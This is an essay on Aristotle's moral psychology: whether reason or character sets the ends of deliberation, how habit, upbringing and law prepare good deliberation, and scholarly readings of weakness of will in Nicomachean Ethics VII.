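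Moss answered in 2011 by comparing the desiring part of a person to a servant. A servant may do well on his own impulses, but only one who follows his master's lead is excellent strictly as a servant. Hämäläinen objects that Aristotle ranks people who think for themselves above those who merely obey, and cites a line of Hesiod that Aristotle quotes in I.4. But Hesiod is ranking whole people, while Moss's servant stands only for the desiring part, which can't think for itself and so can do no better than follow reason.

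A better objection is that reason, the master in this comparison, gets its goals from desire, the servant. In 2014 Moss responded by comparing desire instead to someone who wants things of a certain kind, doesn't know which things really are of that kind, and so obeys a wise friend. For example, a woman who wants to be fair to her children may not know whether fairness means giving each the same amount. She can follow reason's advice about that without getting her wish to be fair from reason.

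Moss also admits that her opponents can better explain how practical wisdom differs from cleverness. If reason identifies the right end, as they think, wise people know something important that a clever crook doesn't. On her view character supplies the end, which makes practical wisdom look like the same cleverness in a person of good character. She replies that reason still has to grasp the end that character has fixed and recognize it as a goal. This helps, but in her account reason's grasp is correct only because the character behind it is good. That dependence doesn't defeat her view, since Aristotle himself says that practical wisdom doesn't develop without virtue.

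Rationalists can also appeal to the ambiguous line at the end of VI.9, "of which practical wisdom is the true apprehension" (1142b31–33). Each reading of "of which" has an advantage:

| "Of which" refers to | Practical wisdom truly grasps | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| the end | what people should aim at | separates practical wisdom clearly from cleverness |
| what promotes the end | how to achieve what people should aim at | matches the division of work in VI.12 and VI.13 |

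Hämäläinen, though a rationalist, prefers the second reading because Aristotle assigns the end to virtue in VI.12 and VI.13. Even the first reading wouldn't refute Moss, because someone can truly grasp an end without having found it by reasoning. The line therefore matters less than the amount of discussion about it suggests.

If practical wisdom doesn't identify the end, a rationalist has to say which part of reason does. Hämäläinen proposes intuitive reason (*nous*), which grasps things without inferring them. In VI.11 Aristotle says that it grasps particular facts in practical matters, and that people come to understand the end from these, since they reach universals from particulars (1143a35–b5). For example, a new manager might notice that a joke embarrassed one colleague and that a quiet word helped another, and learn from many such cases what it means to treat people well. Reaching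 the end this way would fill the gap in the elimination argument of the *Eudemian Ethics*, because it uses intellect but not reasoning.

It is probably the best version of the rationalist view, but Moss can use the same passage. Aristotle adds that we must perceive these particulars, and that this perception is intuitive reason. He apparently saw no need to choose between perceiving and understanding here. The texts show that nobody gets the right end without good character, but they don't clearly show that character can provide the whole content of the end without help from the intellect. I.13 and VI.11 suggest that it can't.

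Pearson argues for a compromise that its supporters call the "Combo" interpretation. According to *Commentary on Pearson*, which defends it, Aristotle thinks that reason sets some goals, desire sets others, and in some cases both do. This fits the range of passages better than either extreme. We would also expect it from someone who counts both thirst and the wish for a good life as desires.

### Are people responsible for their ends?

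Hämäläinen's main objection to Moss is that her reading is incompatible with responsibility. Small children and animals act voluntarily, but Aristotle doesn't hold them responsible as he does adults. Unlike them, adults can make decisions, and Aristotle says in *Eudemian Ethics* II.6 that people are the cause of what they do by decision. Hämäläinen argues that if habit gives people their ends without any contribution from reason, they can't really choose their ends or actions, and nobody could fairly blame them.

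This objection is weaker than it seems. On Moss's reading, adults still deliberate and make decisions, which animals can't do. Aristotle says that all decisions are about things towards the end, so on any reading people don't get their final ends by deciding on them. In *Eudemian Ethics* II.11, just after concluding that virtue and not reasoning makes the end right, he also infers that virtue and vice are voluntary, since it is in a person's power to act well and nothing forces them to act badly (1228a).

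In *Nicomachean Ethics* III.5, Aristotle considers the objection that everyone pursues what appears good but nobody controls this appearance, because how the end appears to each person depends on their character. He replies that if people are somehow responsible for their characters, they are also somehow responsible for how the end appears to them (1114a31–b3). If they aren't, nobody is to blame for doing wrong, but nobody deserves credit for virtue either.

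This reply depends on the claim that people are responsible for their characters, which is doubtful for anyone who had a bad childhood. But the rationalists face the same problem, because they accept that vice stops people from seeing the right end. They too have to explain why we should blame a man whose upbringing left him unable to see it, and blaming him is no easier to justify if his upbringing damaged his reason rather than his sense of what is pleasant.

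### Could an argument change someone's ends?

On Moss's reading, an argument can't normally give anyone a new ultimate end, though it can change what they do. A landlord who cares only about money will replace his roof if someone shows him that a new one costs less than a lawsuit. But no argument will get him to care whether his tenants are warm, because he has never taken any pleasure in other people's comfort. Argument can do much more with a person who already enjoys helping others. It might convince her that her help is humiliating a friend, and that a different kind of help would be better.

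If vice blinds people to the right end, the landlord will follow the argument and remain unconvinced, or agree with it only in words, even on the rationalist reading, which sounds more hopeful. The readings differ more over people with decent habits but only a vague idea of a good life. Irwin's reading implies that they can reason their way to a new end, such as friendship. If Hämäläinen is right, they need to recognize the end rather than deduce it, so an argument could at most direct their attention to cases where they might see it for themselves.

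The life of contemplation is the hardest case for Moss. Aristotle argues in X.7 that it is the happiest life, yet nobody learns to enjoy contemplation by practising generosity or courage. Moss accepts in her 2012 book that the intellect provides the content of the ultimate end here, but she adds that it does so by abstracting from an appearance that character has already supplied. People who value excellent activity in general learn that thinking is the finest kind.

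A rationalist can fairly ask why the same thing couldn't happen with justice or friendship. Moss could answer that children practise fairness and friendship for years before they can follow an argument about either, so habit has already set these goals by then. This is plausible for the broad goals, but less so for an adult who reads about justice and comes to think it requires something of her that nobody she grew up with practised.

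## How do habit, upbringing and law prepare a person to deliberate well?

Aristotle thinks that nobody acquires good goals without good habits, whatever reason also contributes. At the start of *Nicomachean Ethics* II, he says that virtues of thought grow mostly through teaching, while virtues of character come from habit (*ethos*). He derives the Greek word for "of character" (*ethike*) from the word for habit.

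### Learning by doing

Habit can train a thing only in ways its nature allows. A stone can't be trained to move upwards, even by throwing it into the air ten thousand times (1103a20–23). Human nature leaves a person's character open and makes them able to acquire virtue, which they do through habit.

We acquire virtues by practising them, as we do crafts, whereas we have our senses before we use them. Aristotle says that "men become builders by building", and that in the same way they become just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones (1103a31–b2).

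Aristotle thinks practice can make people better or worse. Playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones, and someone who practises the wrong fingering for years will get used to it. This is why learners need teachers. Character develops in the same way. How people treat others in their daily dealings can make them just or unjust, and getting used to fear or to confidence in danger can make them cowardly or brave. So he thinks the habits people form in childhood make "all the difference" (1103b25).

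Practice should change what people feel as well as what they do. In II.3, Aristotle tests whether it has by whether they enjoy the act or find it painful (1104b3–8). Suppose two colleagues leave a party after one drink, one happily and the other resentfully. Only the first is temperate. Aristotle calls the second self-indulgent, which seems harsh, and by the standards of Book VII this person would probably count as self-controlled.

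The difference matters for deliberation because pleasure makes things look good. The resentful colleague has to win an argument with himself at every party, using premises that his appetite keeps changing. Training someone's pleasures therefore also shapes the premises they reason from.

### How can anyone do just acts before being just?

In Book 2, chapter 4, Aristotle raises a difficulty. People who do just acts seem to be just already, as people who write grammatically seem to know grammar already. If so, people can't become just by doing just acts.

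Aristotle first answers that even in grammar, a person can get something right without having the skill. A child may write a correct sentence by luck, or because someone dictated it. Aristotle then argues that virtue requires more than skill does. A well-made table is a good table whatever the carpenter was thinking, but a just act isn't done justly unless the person acts with knowledge, decides to do it for its own sake, and has a firm character. A boy who shares his sweets because his father is watching does what a just person would do, but he doesn't do it for its own sake.

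Hirji (2018), in *Acting virtuously as an end in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, puts this as a distinction between virtuous actions and "acting virtuously", which means doing such an action as an exercise of one's virtuous character. On her view the boy's act really is just. Iakovos Vasiliou defends a version of the opposite view, on which a learner's acts are not fully virtuous. Hirji's reading seems better to me as an account of this chapter — 

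Aristotle says that acts are just when they are the kind a just person would do. If learners' acts weren't really just, he would have failed to show that people become just by doing just acts.

Aristotle adds that knowledge has "little or no weight" in having a virtue, while the other two conditions count for everything and come from doing just and temperate acts often (1105b1–5). People who "take refuge in theory" expect philosophy to make them good, and he compares them to patients who listen carefully to the doctor but do nothing the doctor ordered.

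Hämäläinen reports that some 19th-century interpreters used this remark to argue that people can recognize good ends without reason. But knowledge is still one of the three conditions, so nobody acts virtuously without it. The second condition also requires thought, because a decision involves deliberation, and in VI.13 Aristotle says that full virtue requires practical wisdom. The knowledge that counts for little is probably the kind people can get by being told. For example, people who don't repay their debts usually know that they ought to.

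Aristotle's remark in Book V that the same science deals with contraries, but a state of character does not produce contrary results (1129a11–17), helps to explain what the other conditions add. Medical knowledge equips a doctor to cure or to poison, which is why, in the *Metaphysics*, something else had to determine which the doctor does. Justice doesn't equip anyone to cheat as well as to deal fairly. A just accountant may know exactly how to hide money, but her character disposes her not to do it.

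### "The that" and "the because"

Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, argues that habit gives people knowledge as well as training their desires. He starts from I.4, where Aristotle says that students need a good upbringing before they can follow lectures on what is noble and just (1095b4–8). Such a student already has "the that", the fact that certain things are noble or just, and doesn't yet need "the because", the reason why they are.

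Suppose a girl's parents tell her that sharing her toys is fair, and make her do it. At first she has only their word for it. As she keeps sharing she comes to enjoy it, and Burnyeat thinks this is how she learns for herself that what they told her is true. When she now says that sharing is fair, she means it in a way she couldn't when she was repeating her parents. She still can't explain why fairness belongs to a good life. Aristotle's lectures are meant to help her understand this, and until she does, she doesn't have practical wisdom or, strictly speaking, any of the virtues.

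Burnyeat's best evidence is a sentence in I.7, where Aristotle says that we grasp some starting points by induction, some by perception and some "by a certain habituation" (1098b3–4). Aristotle thus lists habituation among the ways of coming to know things. Smith (1988) concludes that students of ethics have to start with a kind of knowledge, and not just with habits that happen to agree with reason. Burnyeat adds that this knowledge is a general attitude, which a learner picks up from many different cases and which no rule fully captures.

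It is less clear how the enjoyment arises. To enjoy sharing because it is fair, the girl must already value fairness. If she enjoys it because her parents praise her, she has learned only that sharing gets her praise. Burnyeat can say that at first she simply believes her parents that fairness is valuable, but this doesn't explain why she would start to like it. Aristotle's principle that "states of character arise out of like activities" makes her liking for fairness harder to explain, since years of sharing for praise should produce someone fond of praise.

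Marta Jimenez answers that learners can have better motives than this. According to Hirji, an important part of Jimenez's view is that someone who isn't yet virtuous can do a virtuous action with much the same motivation as a virtuous person. In *Aristotle on Shame and Learning to Be Good* (2020), Jimenez argues that shame provides this motivation. If the girl would be ashamed to keep all the toys, she already cares about what kind of act it would be, not only about what her parents will do to her. Her practice then resembles a just person's activity in motive as well as outward form.

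This fits III.8, where Aristotle says that citizens who face danger out of shame and a desire for honour come closest to real courage. He ranks them above soldiers whose commanders force them to fight (1116a17–b3). It also fits IV.9, where he says shame is more like a feeling than a virtue and suits the young (1128b10–20). But people often feel ashamed of whatever those around them look down on. A boy in a family of thieves may be ashamed of losing his nerve during a burglary, so shame helps only learners whose families and friends admire roughly the right things.

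### Is habit just repetition?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle* says that *hexis*, Aristotle's word for the kind of state a virtue is, means an active condition. It traces many readers' belief that he recommends a life of mindless routine to translations of the word. The definition is fair as an account of what virtue is, but it doesn't explain how repeating an act could teach anyone judgement.

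Richard Sorabji denies that habituation is "a mindless process". The learner has to work out what each situation calls for, and gradually comes to like responding that way. Aristotle's account of the mean in II.6 supports him. If ten pounds of food is too much for someone and two pounds too little, a trainer doesn't conclude that everyone should eat six, which would be too little for the wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner (1106a36–b4). So someone who ate six pounds at every meal would not be practising temperance merely by repeating the act.

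Good judgement requires experience as well as good habits. *Empeiria and Good Habits in Aristotle's Ethics* accepts that Aristotle connects experience (*empeiria*) closely with habit, but argues that the two play different roles in moral development. This seems right, since a new nurse may want to do the right thing and enjoy doing it, yet fail to notice that a patient is hiding his pain. More practice in kindness won't help her much unless she also gets to know patients.

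### Why arguments need the help of law

In the last chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book 10), Aristotle asks how to put all this into practice. He says that if arguments were enough to make people good, those who supplied them would rightly have earned large rewards (1179b4–7). In fact, he says, arguments encourage young people who already love what is noble, but have no effect on most people, who refrain from bad acts out of fear rather than shame. Such people don't know what is noble and truly pleasant because they have never tasted it (1179b15). Burnyeat's girl has tasted it, so an argument about fairness can influence her.

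Aristotle compares the learner's soul to soil that someone has to prepare before the seed will grow (1179b24–26). Someone who lives by his feelings won't listen to an argument against them, and wouldn't understand it if he did. Even a sound argument needs a listener who cares about what its premises describe, just as a doctor needs to want to heal as well as know how.

Aristotle gives two reasons why this preparation should be a matter for law rather than left to parents. The first is that most young people find a temperate life unpleasant, but it stops being painful once it is customary (1179b32–35). It is easier for a child to go to bed at eight if all her friends do. The second is that a father's orders lack the necessary force, and that people hate individuals who thwart their impulses but don't find the law burdensome when it does so (1180a18–24). This last claim is too optimistic, since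 people often complain about their taxes, but a smoker probably minds a smoking ban less than a stranger telling him to put out his cigarette.

Aristotle sees value in private upbringing. Parents have their children's affection, and they can adapt their teaching to each child, just as a boxing instructor doesn't teach every pupil the same style (1180b3–12). He thinks parents would raise their children better if they learned to think like lawmakers, who know what is good for people in general.

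Adults need laws too, because most people "obey necessity rather than argument" (1180a4–5). This leaves a gap in Aristotle's account: if states of character come from activities like them, people who obey the law only from fear of punishment will become cautious rather than just. Aristotle may accept this, since he says that we should perhaps be content with "some share of virtue" even when all the right influences are present (1179b18–20). On this reading, law can form the characters of the young but only restrain adults who missed that training, though he doesn't clearly separate these two roles.

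Law also depends on habit for its force. In *Politics* II.8, Aristotle discusses a proposal by the town planner Hippodamus to honour anyone who discovers something useful to the city, and asks whether cities should change their laws whenever they find better ones. He begins with the case for change, which is that medicine improved by departing from tradition and that some old laws were absurd. At Cumae, for example, a man accused of murder counted as guilty if the accuser could produce enough witnesses from his own family.

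Aristotle thinks comparing changes in law to advances in medicine is misleading. A better treatment works as soon as a doctor uses it, whereas the law "has no power to command obedience except that of habit" (1269a20–21), and habits take time to form. Each change therefore weakens the law a little, even if the new version is better, so a small improvement may not be worth making. If a town altered its parking rules every month, drivers would soon stop reading the signs. The argument leaves room for large reforms, but Aristotle gives no way of telling how large an improvement has to be to justify a change.

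In *On the Motion of Animals* 10, Aristotle compares an animal's body to a city under good laws (703a29–b2). Once order is established, the city doesn't need a monarch to supervise each task, because the citizens do their own work out of habit. In the same way, the parts of an animal do their work by nature, so they don't each need a soul. Gregoric explains that "laws" here include unwritten customs, which Aristotle considers more important than written laws (*Politics* III.16, 1287b5–8), and that the citizens obey because of their character, not for fear of punishment. A ruler who had to oversee everything would be extremely busy and could hold the city together only by force.

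Although the comparison is about limbs and organs, not character, it also suggests what habit does for deliberation. An honest woman doesn't work out each morning whether to pay for her coffee, so she can keep her thinking for difficult questions. Gregoric points out that the comparison rules out only a monarch who meddles in every task, and that Aristotle might still want a monarch as the source of the city's good order. Good habits likewise leave reason with plenty to do. They also have to be effective, and Aristotle elsewhere likens the weak-willed person to a city that has good laws and ignores them.

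### When the rule doesn't fit the case

Someone has to work out what the laws should be, and in VI.8 Aristotle treats this lawmaking as the controlling form of practical wisdom about the city. He says that this wisdom is the same state of mind as practical wisdom about one's own life, though the two differ in definition (1141b23–33). He adds that perhaps nobody's own good can exist without a household and a constitution (1142a9–10). Anna could ring an adviser who might get her friend's debt payments reduced, partly because earlier lawmakers had thought about debt.

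Laws are general, however, and deliberation has to end in a particular act. Aristotle says that people can go wrong about the general point or the particular one. They may not know that heavy water is bad, or that this water is heavy (1142a20–23). A good upbringing can teach the general point, but only experience helps much with the particular one. Aristotle thinks this is why there are brilliant young mathematicians but no young people with practical wisdom.

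Sometimes a person gets the facts right but the general rule fails. In Book 5, chapter 10, Aristotle argues that every law is universal, but that on some subjects no universal statement is correct, so lawmakers settle for what holds for the most part, knowing that it will sometimes give the wrong result (1137b13–16). When it does, the right course is to say what the lawmaker would have said if he had been there. Aristotle calls this equity. In the *Rhetoric*, he imagines a law against striking people with a piece of metal, and a man wearing a ring who hits someone (I.13, 1374a31–b1). The man has broken the law as written, but he hasn't done what it was meant to prevent. Equity works like the lead ruler that builders used on the island of Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

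Equity has the same structure as deliberation. The judge holds the lawmaker's end fixed and asks what would serve it here, treating the wording of the law as a means that has failed in this case. The danger is that anyone who finds a rule inconvenient can claim to know what the lawmaker wanted. Aristotle's safeguard is character, since he describes the equitable person as someone who tends to take less than his share even when the law is on his side (1137b34–1138a2). Guest (2017), in *Justice as Lawfulness and Equity as a Virtue in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, takes equity in its broad sense to be superlatively good character. MacIntyre (1981), in *After Virtue*, goes further and says that only someone who has the virtue of justice can know how to apply the law at all.

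Aristotle says in II.6 that there is no right time or right way to commit adultery, theft or murder (1107a8–17). MacIntyre thinks a community needs such absolute prohibitions as well as virtues, because certain acts destroy the relationships that let its members pursue anything together. These prohibitions also simplify deliberation, since people with a decent upbringing, like Anna, don't have to consider whether to steal.

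### Does good deliberation depend on where someone grew up?

If habits supply the starting points of deliberation, and laws and customs shape habits, people may be deliberating from whatever rules they grew up with. A Spartan and an Athenian would start from different premises, and each would find his own obvious. We can't tell which of them is right by what they enjoy, because a boy whose brothers taught him to bully smaller children may enjoy bullying as much as a girl who learned to share enjoys sharing.

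MacIntyre finds a tension throughout the *Ethics*. Aristotle sets out to describe what is good for human beings as such, but he also thinks he is stating what an educated Athenian already believes, and he holds that people can fully exercise the virtues only in a Greek city-state.

Aristotle says in the *Politics* that people in general seek the good, "and not merely what their fathers had" (1269a3–4), and he judges actual laws by that standard. Sparta is the best example, because in *Nicomachean Ethics* X.9 he praises it as almost the only city whose lawmaker paid attention to upbringing. But in *Politics* II.9 he argues, following Plato, that the Spartans trained themselves only in the part of virtue that wins wars, and were ruined once they had an empire because they knew nothing of the arts of peace. He adds that their way of life was so strict that they escaped from it into secret pleasures.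 Their training therefore hadn't made them temperate by the test of *Ethics* II.3, which requires a temperate person to enjoy abstaining.

Burnyeat's distinction provides another reply. Someone who has only "the that" can't tell which parts of their upbringing were mistaken, but someone who also grasps "the because" may be able to. If a man learns as a boy to be generous to his relatives, and later understands that generosity is good because it meets people's needs, he has a reason to wonder why it should stop at relatives. Burnyeat says that this understanding finally corrects a person's perception of "the that" as well as completing it. So people start from the premises their upbringing gave them and can revise some in the light of others. It is hard to see how else they could revise them, since a critic who rejects one part of his upbringing usually relies on another part to do it.

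This shows that people can correct what they grew up with, but not that they will. Aristotle also appeals to natural justice, which is the same everywhere, but as MacIntyre says, his remarks on it are so brief that they are cryptic. The replies work only for people whose upbringing was good enough to give them the means to correct it. Someone whose upbringing was bad throughout could not correct it.

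Aristotle's own views on slavery suggest that even a good upbringing may not be enough to prepare a person to deliberate well. In *Politics* I.3, he reports the view that slavery is contrary to nature and rests on force (1253b20–23), but he goes on to argue that some people are slaves by nature. Yet he also says in *Nicomachean Ethics* VIII.11 that a master can be friends with a slave as a human being, because there seems to be some justice between any two people who can share in law and agreement (1161b5–8). That comes close to a premise against slavery, but he did not conclude from it that slavery was wrong.

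## Can someone know what is best and not do it?

People sometimes draw the right conclusion about what to do, decide to act on it, and then do something else. A man resolves to stop after two drinks, knows why he should, and orders a third. Aristotle calls this *akrasia*, or weakness of will ("incontinence" in Ross's translation), and discusses it in *Nicomachean Ethics* VII. It is more puzzling than failing to draw the right conclusion, as Aristotle himself did when he had the makings of an argument against slavery.

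This is the hardest case for any account of how knowledge leads to action, including Aristotle's. Besides knowing what is best, the man wishes to stay sober, has deliberated, and has made a decision, which by Aristotle's definition is already a desire. He seems to have everything he needs to act.

Aristotle's notion of weakness of will is narrower than the modern one. Müller (2015), in *Aristotle on Actions from Lack of Control*, notes that philosophers now usually mean any free action against one's better judgement, while Aristotle means giving in to an appetite against one's decision. Erginel (2016), in *Akrasia and conflict in the Nicomachean Ethics*, adds that the decision must be right and the pleasure bodily. A man who wrongly believes that fish is bad for him but can't resist eating it is weak-willed only in a qualified sense, as is someone who loses his temper. Aristotle thinks giving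 in to anger is less disgraceful because anger partly listens to reason, like a hasty servant who runs off before hearing the whole order (1149a25–28).

### The puzzle

In Nicomachean Ethics VII.2, Aristotle asks how someone who judges rightly can act against that judgment. Socrates held that nobody does, because nothing could master knowledge and drag it about like a slave. Aristotle replies that this "plainly contradicts the observed facts" (1145b27–28). But he adds that if ignorance is the cause, we need to ask what kind it is, since the person clearly doesn't think, before the passion comes over him, that he ought to do the thing.

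The observed facts Aristotle appeals to are, as Müller says, what people commonly say about weakness of will. Socrates never denied that they have the experience, only their explanation that pleasure overcame what they knew. So Aristotle can't refute him just by pointing to people who drink too much.

Some people had proposed as a compromise that pleasure can overcome opinion but nothing can overcome knowledge. Aristotle rejects this because we sympathize with people who abandon a weak conviction under strong temptation, but we blame the weak-willed. He adds that some people are as sure of their opinions as others are of what they know (1146b26–30). He also denies that pleasure overcomes practical wisdom, since a practically wise person has good character and acts on what they know. So he needs another sense in which someone can know better and still do wrong.

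### Four ways of knowing and not knowing

Aristotle takes up the question in VII.3, in four steps (1146b31–1147b19). The first is that a person can have knowledge without using it. In Müller's example, Vrinda decides not to drink at a party because she is driving home. She gets absorbed in a conversation, absent-mindedly pours herself some wine and drinks it. Aristotle would not find this strange, but he would if she drank the wine with her reason for refusing it in mind.

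Aristotle's second step is to distinguish universal from particular premises in practical reasoning. A man may know that dry food is good for every human being, that he is human, and that food of a certain kind is dry, but fail to notice that the food in front of him is of that kind (1147a4–7). Suppose Vrinda argues in her conversation that no driver should drink, but sips her wine as she talks because she has forgotten that she is the driver. She is using her universal premise but not the particular one.

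Vrinda isn't weak-willed in either version, because she would put the glass down if someone reminded her, whereas the man ordering his third drink doesn't need reminding. *Akrasia and Perceptual Illusion* (Moss, 2009) accordingly follows Anthony Kenny in taking these steps to show only that there is a harmless sense in which people knowingly do what they shouldn't.

Aristotle gets to weakness of will itself in the third step. People who are asleep, mad or drunk have knowledge in one sense but not in another (1147a10–18). A sleeping doctor hasn't forgotten what she knows about medicine, but she can't use it until her body changes. Anger, sexual desire and similar passions also alter the body, and Aristotle says that weak-willed people are in much the same condition as people who are asleep, mad or drunk.

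The obvious objection is that weak-willed people often say, as they act, that they shouldn't be doing it. Aristotle answers that saying this doesn't prove they know it. Drunk people can recite the verses of Empedocles, a 5th-century BC philosopher, and beginners can string together the phrases of a science before they understand it. He thinks weak-willed people talk like actors (1147a18–24).

This answer makes the theory hard to test. If a smoker's "I know I shouldn't" never counts as evidence that he knows, nothing he could say would show that Aristotle is wrong. People sometimes say such things without meaning them, but Aristotle needs this to be true every time, and he gives no argument for that.

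### The sweet thing

The fourth step is about causes and relies on the practical syllogism. If everything sweet ought to be tasted, and this is sweet, then someone who can taste it, and whom nothing prevents, must do so at once (1147a25–31). He then describes a person who has one universal opinion that forbids tasting and another that everything sweet is pleasant. We can write this out as two rival syllogisms:

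| | Against tasting | In favour of tasting |
|---|---|---|
| Universal premise | "Nothing unhealthy should be tasted" | "Everything sweet is pleasant" |
| Particular premise | "This is unhealthy" | "This is sweet" |
| Conclusion | "This should not be tasted" | "This is pleasant" |
| Desire | A wish to be healthy | An appetite for sweet things |

Aristotle doesn't say why the first opinion forbids tasting, so "unhealthy" is a guess. Kenny and Price think he describes only the second syllogism and leaves readers to supply the first.

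The two conclusions don't contradict each other. Anyone can consistently believe that a cake is pleasant and that they shouldn't eat it. Aristotle makes this point when he says that the appetite is contrary to the right rule, while the opinion is contrary only incidentally (1147b1–3). So the weak-willed person hasn't made a mistake in logic. The reasoning on the right doesn't even lead to the conclusion that they should eat the cake. They eat it because they also have an appetite, which "can move each of our bodily parts" (1147a35), presumably through the heating and cooling that Aristotle describes in *On the Motion of Animals*. He adds that other animals can't be weak-willed because they have no universal judgements for their appetites to conflict with.

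Moss doubts that weakness of will always involves the second syllogism. In VII.6 Aristotle says that appetite springs towards a thing as soon as reason *or perception* presents it as pleasant (1149a34–b1). This is surely more realistic, since hardly anyone infers from a rule about sweet things that a cake will taste nice.

### What Aristotle concedes to Socrates

At the end of the chapter Aristotle says that what Socrates wanted to establish "actually seems to result" (1147b15). In Ross's translation, "the last premiss" is an opinion about something we perceive, and it determines what we do. A person overcome by passion either lacks this premiss or has it only in the way a drunk has the verses of Empedocles, which he can recite without knowing what they mean. Passion overpowers only this perceptual knowledge, not knowledge in the strict sense, which is universal. A man on a diet who reaches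 for the cake still knows that such food is bad for him, but he no longer fully grasps that this slice is such food.

Aristotle concedes less to Socrates than he seems to. In the *Protagoras*, Socrates said that nobody acts against their beliefs about what is best, even when those beliefs fall short of knowledge, and Aristotle has just argued that the difference between knowledge and opinion doesn't matter here. If passion can overpower my firm judgement that this slice is bad for me, then something Socrates thought impossible does happen, though only to judgements about particulars.

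Socrates thinks a mistake in measuring pleasures comes first and leads to the bad choice, whereas Aristotle thinks the appetite comes first and causes the ignorance. On Aristotle's account, learning to measure pleasures better wouldn't help the man on the diet much, because he measured correctly before he got hungry.

### Does the weak-willed person reach the right conclusion?

Many scholars, including David Bostock and W. F. R. Hardie, think that weak-willed people never conclude "I should not taste this", because they don't grasp the particular premise or aren't attending to it. These scholars rely mainly on two of Aristotle's claims. He says that someone who puts the premises together must act at once, so a person who fails to act can't have put them together. He also says that the weak-willed person lacks the last premise.

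On the rival reading, the person grasps the conclusion but does not act on it. David Charles and Sarah Broadie have defended versions of this reading, and they interpret both pieces of evidence differently. The Greek word for "premise", *protasis*, can also mean "proposition", and the last proposition of a syllogism is its conclusion. Aristotle also says that a person is bound to act only if nothing prevents it, and a contrary appetite might do so.

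Erginel supports this last point with the next sentence of the text, where Aristotle uses the same verb for something within the person, the opinion that forbids tasting. Müller replies that when Aristotle discusses action or movement, he uses the verb for outside interference. He adds that if the verb also covered contrary desires, the principle would mean only that people act on their premises unless they don't want to. The sentence Erginel cites is good evidence because it follows so closely, but Müller is right that the principle would then explain very little.

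The first reading has other problems:

- If the man doesn't realize that the slice is unhealthy, he doesn't willingly eat something unhealthy. But Aristotle says that weak-willed people act willingly, knowing in a sense both what they are doing and what for (1152a15–16).
- The same feature can make a thing both attractive and forbidden. Müller gives the example of deep-fried food, which someone may crave and have sworn off for the same reason, that it is deep-fried. It is hard to see how they could notice this for one purpose and miss it for the other.
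- There seems to be no room for a struggle. W. D. Ross complained that if the person never has the particular premise, or has already lost it, nothing is left for appetite to fight.

Aristotle's division of weak-willed people in VII.7 provides a clearer test. Some are impetuous and follow their feelings because they haven't deliberated. Others are weak and, after deliberating, "fail, owing to their emotion, to stand by" the result (1150b19–22). The first reading may be right about impetuous people, but weak people do reach a conclusion, so it can't be right that they never grasp what they should do.

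The second reading passes this test easily but has trouble elsewhere. Aristotle says that the ignorance later dissolves and the person regains knowledge, as people do when they wake or sober up (1147b6–9). Some readers have suggested that the ignorance consists in failing to act. Richard Kraut, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alternate Readings of Aristotle on Akrasia*, objects that people can later regain a clear view of what they should have done, but not an action they didn't perform. Erginel also counted 23 uses of the Greek word for ignorance in the *Nicomachean Ethics* and found that all refer to some failure of understanding.

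### Losing the conclusion on the way

Erginel and Müller both solve the problem by separating what happens before the act from what happens during it. In Erginel's example, a man on a strict diet struggles over some chocolate cake and sees clearly that he shouldn't eat it. Then his appetite takes over, and his grasp of this fades until it is no better than a drunk's. He eats the cake, his understanding returns, and he regrets it. On this view, Aristotle's two descriptions of ignorance match his two kinds of people. Impetuous people don't have the conclusion at all, while weak people have it only in the way a drunk has the verses he recites.

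This reading fits VII.3 and VII.7 better than either of the older ones, but it fits less well with the comparison in I.13 between the weak-willed person and someone with a paralysed limb. Erginel argues that Aristotle is describing what such people are like in general and never says the struggle continues during the act. But the paralysed limb goes left at the moment its owner means to move it right, which suggests that the struggle does continue.

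The view also needs to explain how appetite could make someone lose a conclusion they have just reached. Moss compares the weak-willed person to someone with a fever who sees animals in the lines on a wall, an example from Aristotle's work on dreams. As long as his reason can contradict the appearance, he stays in bed. If the fever disables his reason, he gets up to swat at the animals. Moss argues that appetite likewise alters the body so that reason stops contradicting the appearance of the cake as good. The wish to be healthy is then left without support, rather than overpowered by a stronger appetite.

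Moss argues that someone whose reason has stopped working can still find the cake, just as a child who hears his father mention a cake in the cupboard can still go and get it after his father has fallen asleep. Müller similarly argues that experience, by which Aristotle means practical know-how built up from memories, lets people know how to get what they want without having to think about whether to get it. He imagines a smoker who gives in late at night and finds that he has run out of cigarettes. The smoker now has to deliberate about where to get some, which starts him reasoning again, so he may remember why he quit.

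This is still doubtful as psychology. The philosopher J. L. Austin objected that people often give in to temptation quite calmly, and it is hard to believe that wanting a biscuit can suspend anyone's reason. Müller replies that the appetite needn't be strong if the person is badly prepared for it, just as even a mild storm can sink a boat with an inexperienced crew. Aristotle does say that weak-willed people are like those who get drunk on less wine than most (1151a3–5). This explains why some people give in more easily than others, but it doesn't show that they lose their reason when they do.

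Aristotle doesn't describe the moment when the person gives in, and refers readers to students of nature for how the ignorance ends. Müller infers that the change is purely bodily. The dieting man's decision stops working, and the appetite he already had moves him. On many modern accounts, he would instead choose to abandon his decision. The lack of such a choice seems to make him less responsible, but Aristotle still blames him, probably because most people can resist such pleasures and he could have trained himself to do the same. He could also have seen the temptation coming and prepared for it, which Aristotle compares to tickling someone first so that they can't tickle you (1150b22–25).

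### Four characters and a city

The weak-willed person is one of four types that Aristotle compares in Book VII. When discussing bodily pleasures, he calls the virtuous person temperate and the vicious person self-indulgent.

| Character | Judgement | Desire | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | Right | Appetite agrees with the judgement | Right, and gladly |
| Self-controlled | Right | Bad appetite conflicts with the decision | Right, against appetite |
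| Weak-willed | Right, though perhaps not during the act | Bad appetite conflicts with the decision | Wrong, with regret afterwards |
| Vicious | Wrong: "I should always pursue the pleasure at hand" | Appetite agrees with the judgement | Wrong, without regret |

The first two look alike from the outside, as the two colleagues leaving the party did, and so do the last two. Self-control is different from sticking to every decision. Self-controlled people resist appetite but may be quite easy to persuade, whereas stubborn people won't give in to argument (1151b4–10). Not everyone who abandons a resolution is weak-willed, either. In a play by Sophocles, Neoptolemus agrees to lie for Odysseus and then finds he can't go through with it, and Aristotle praises him for this.

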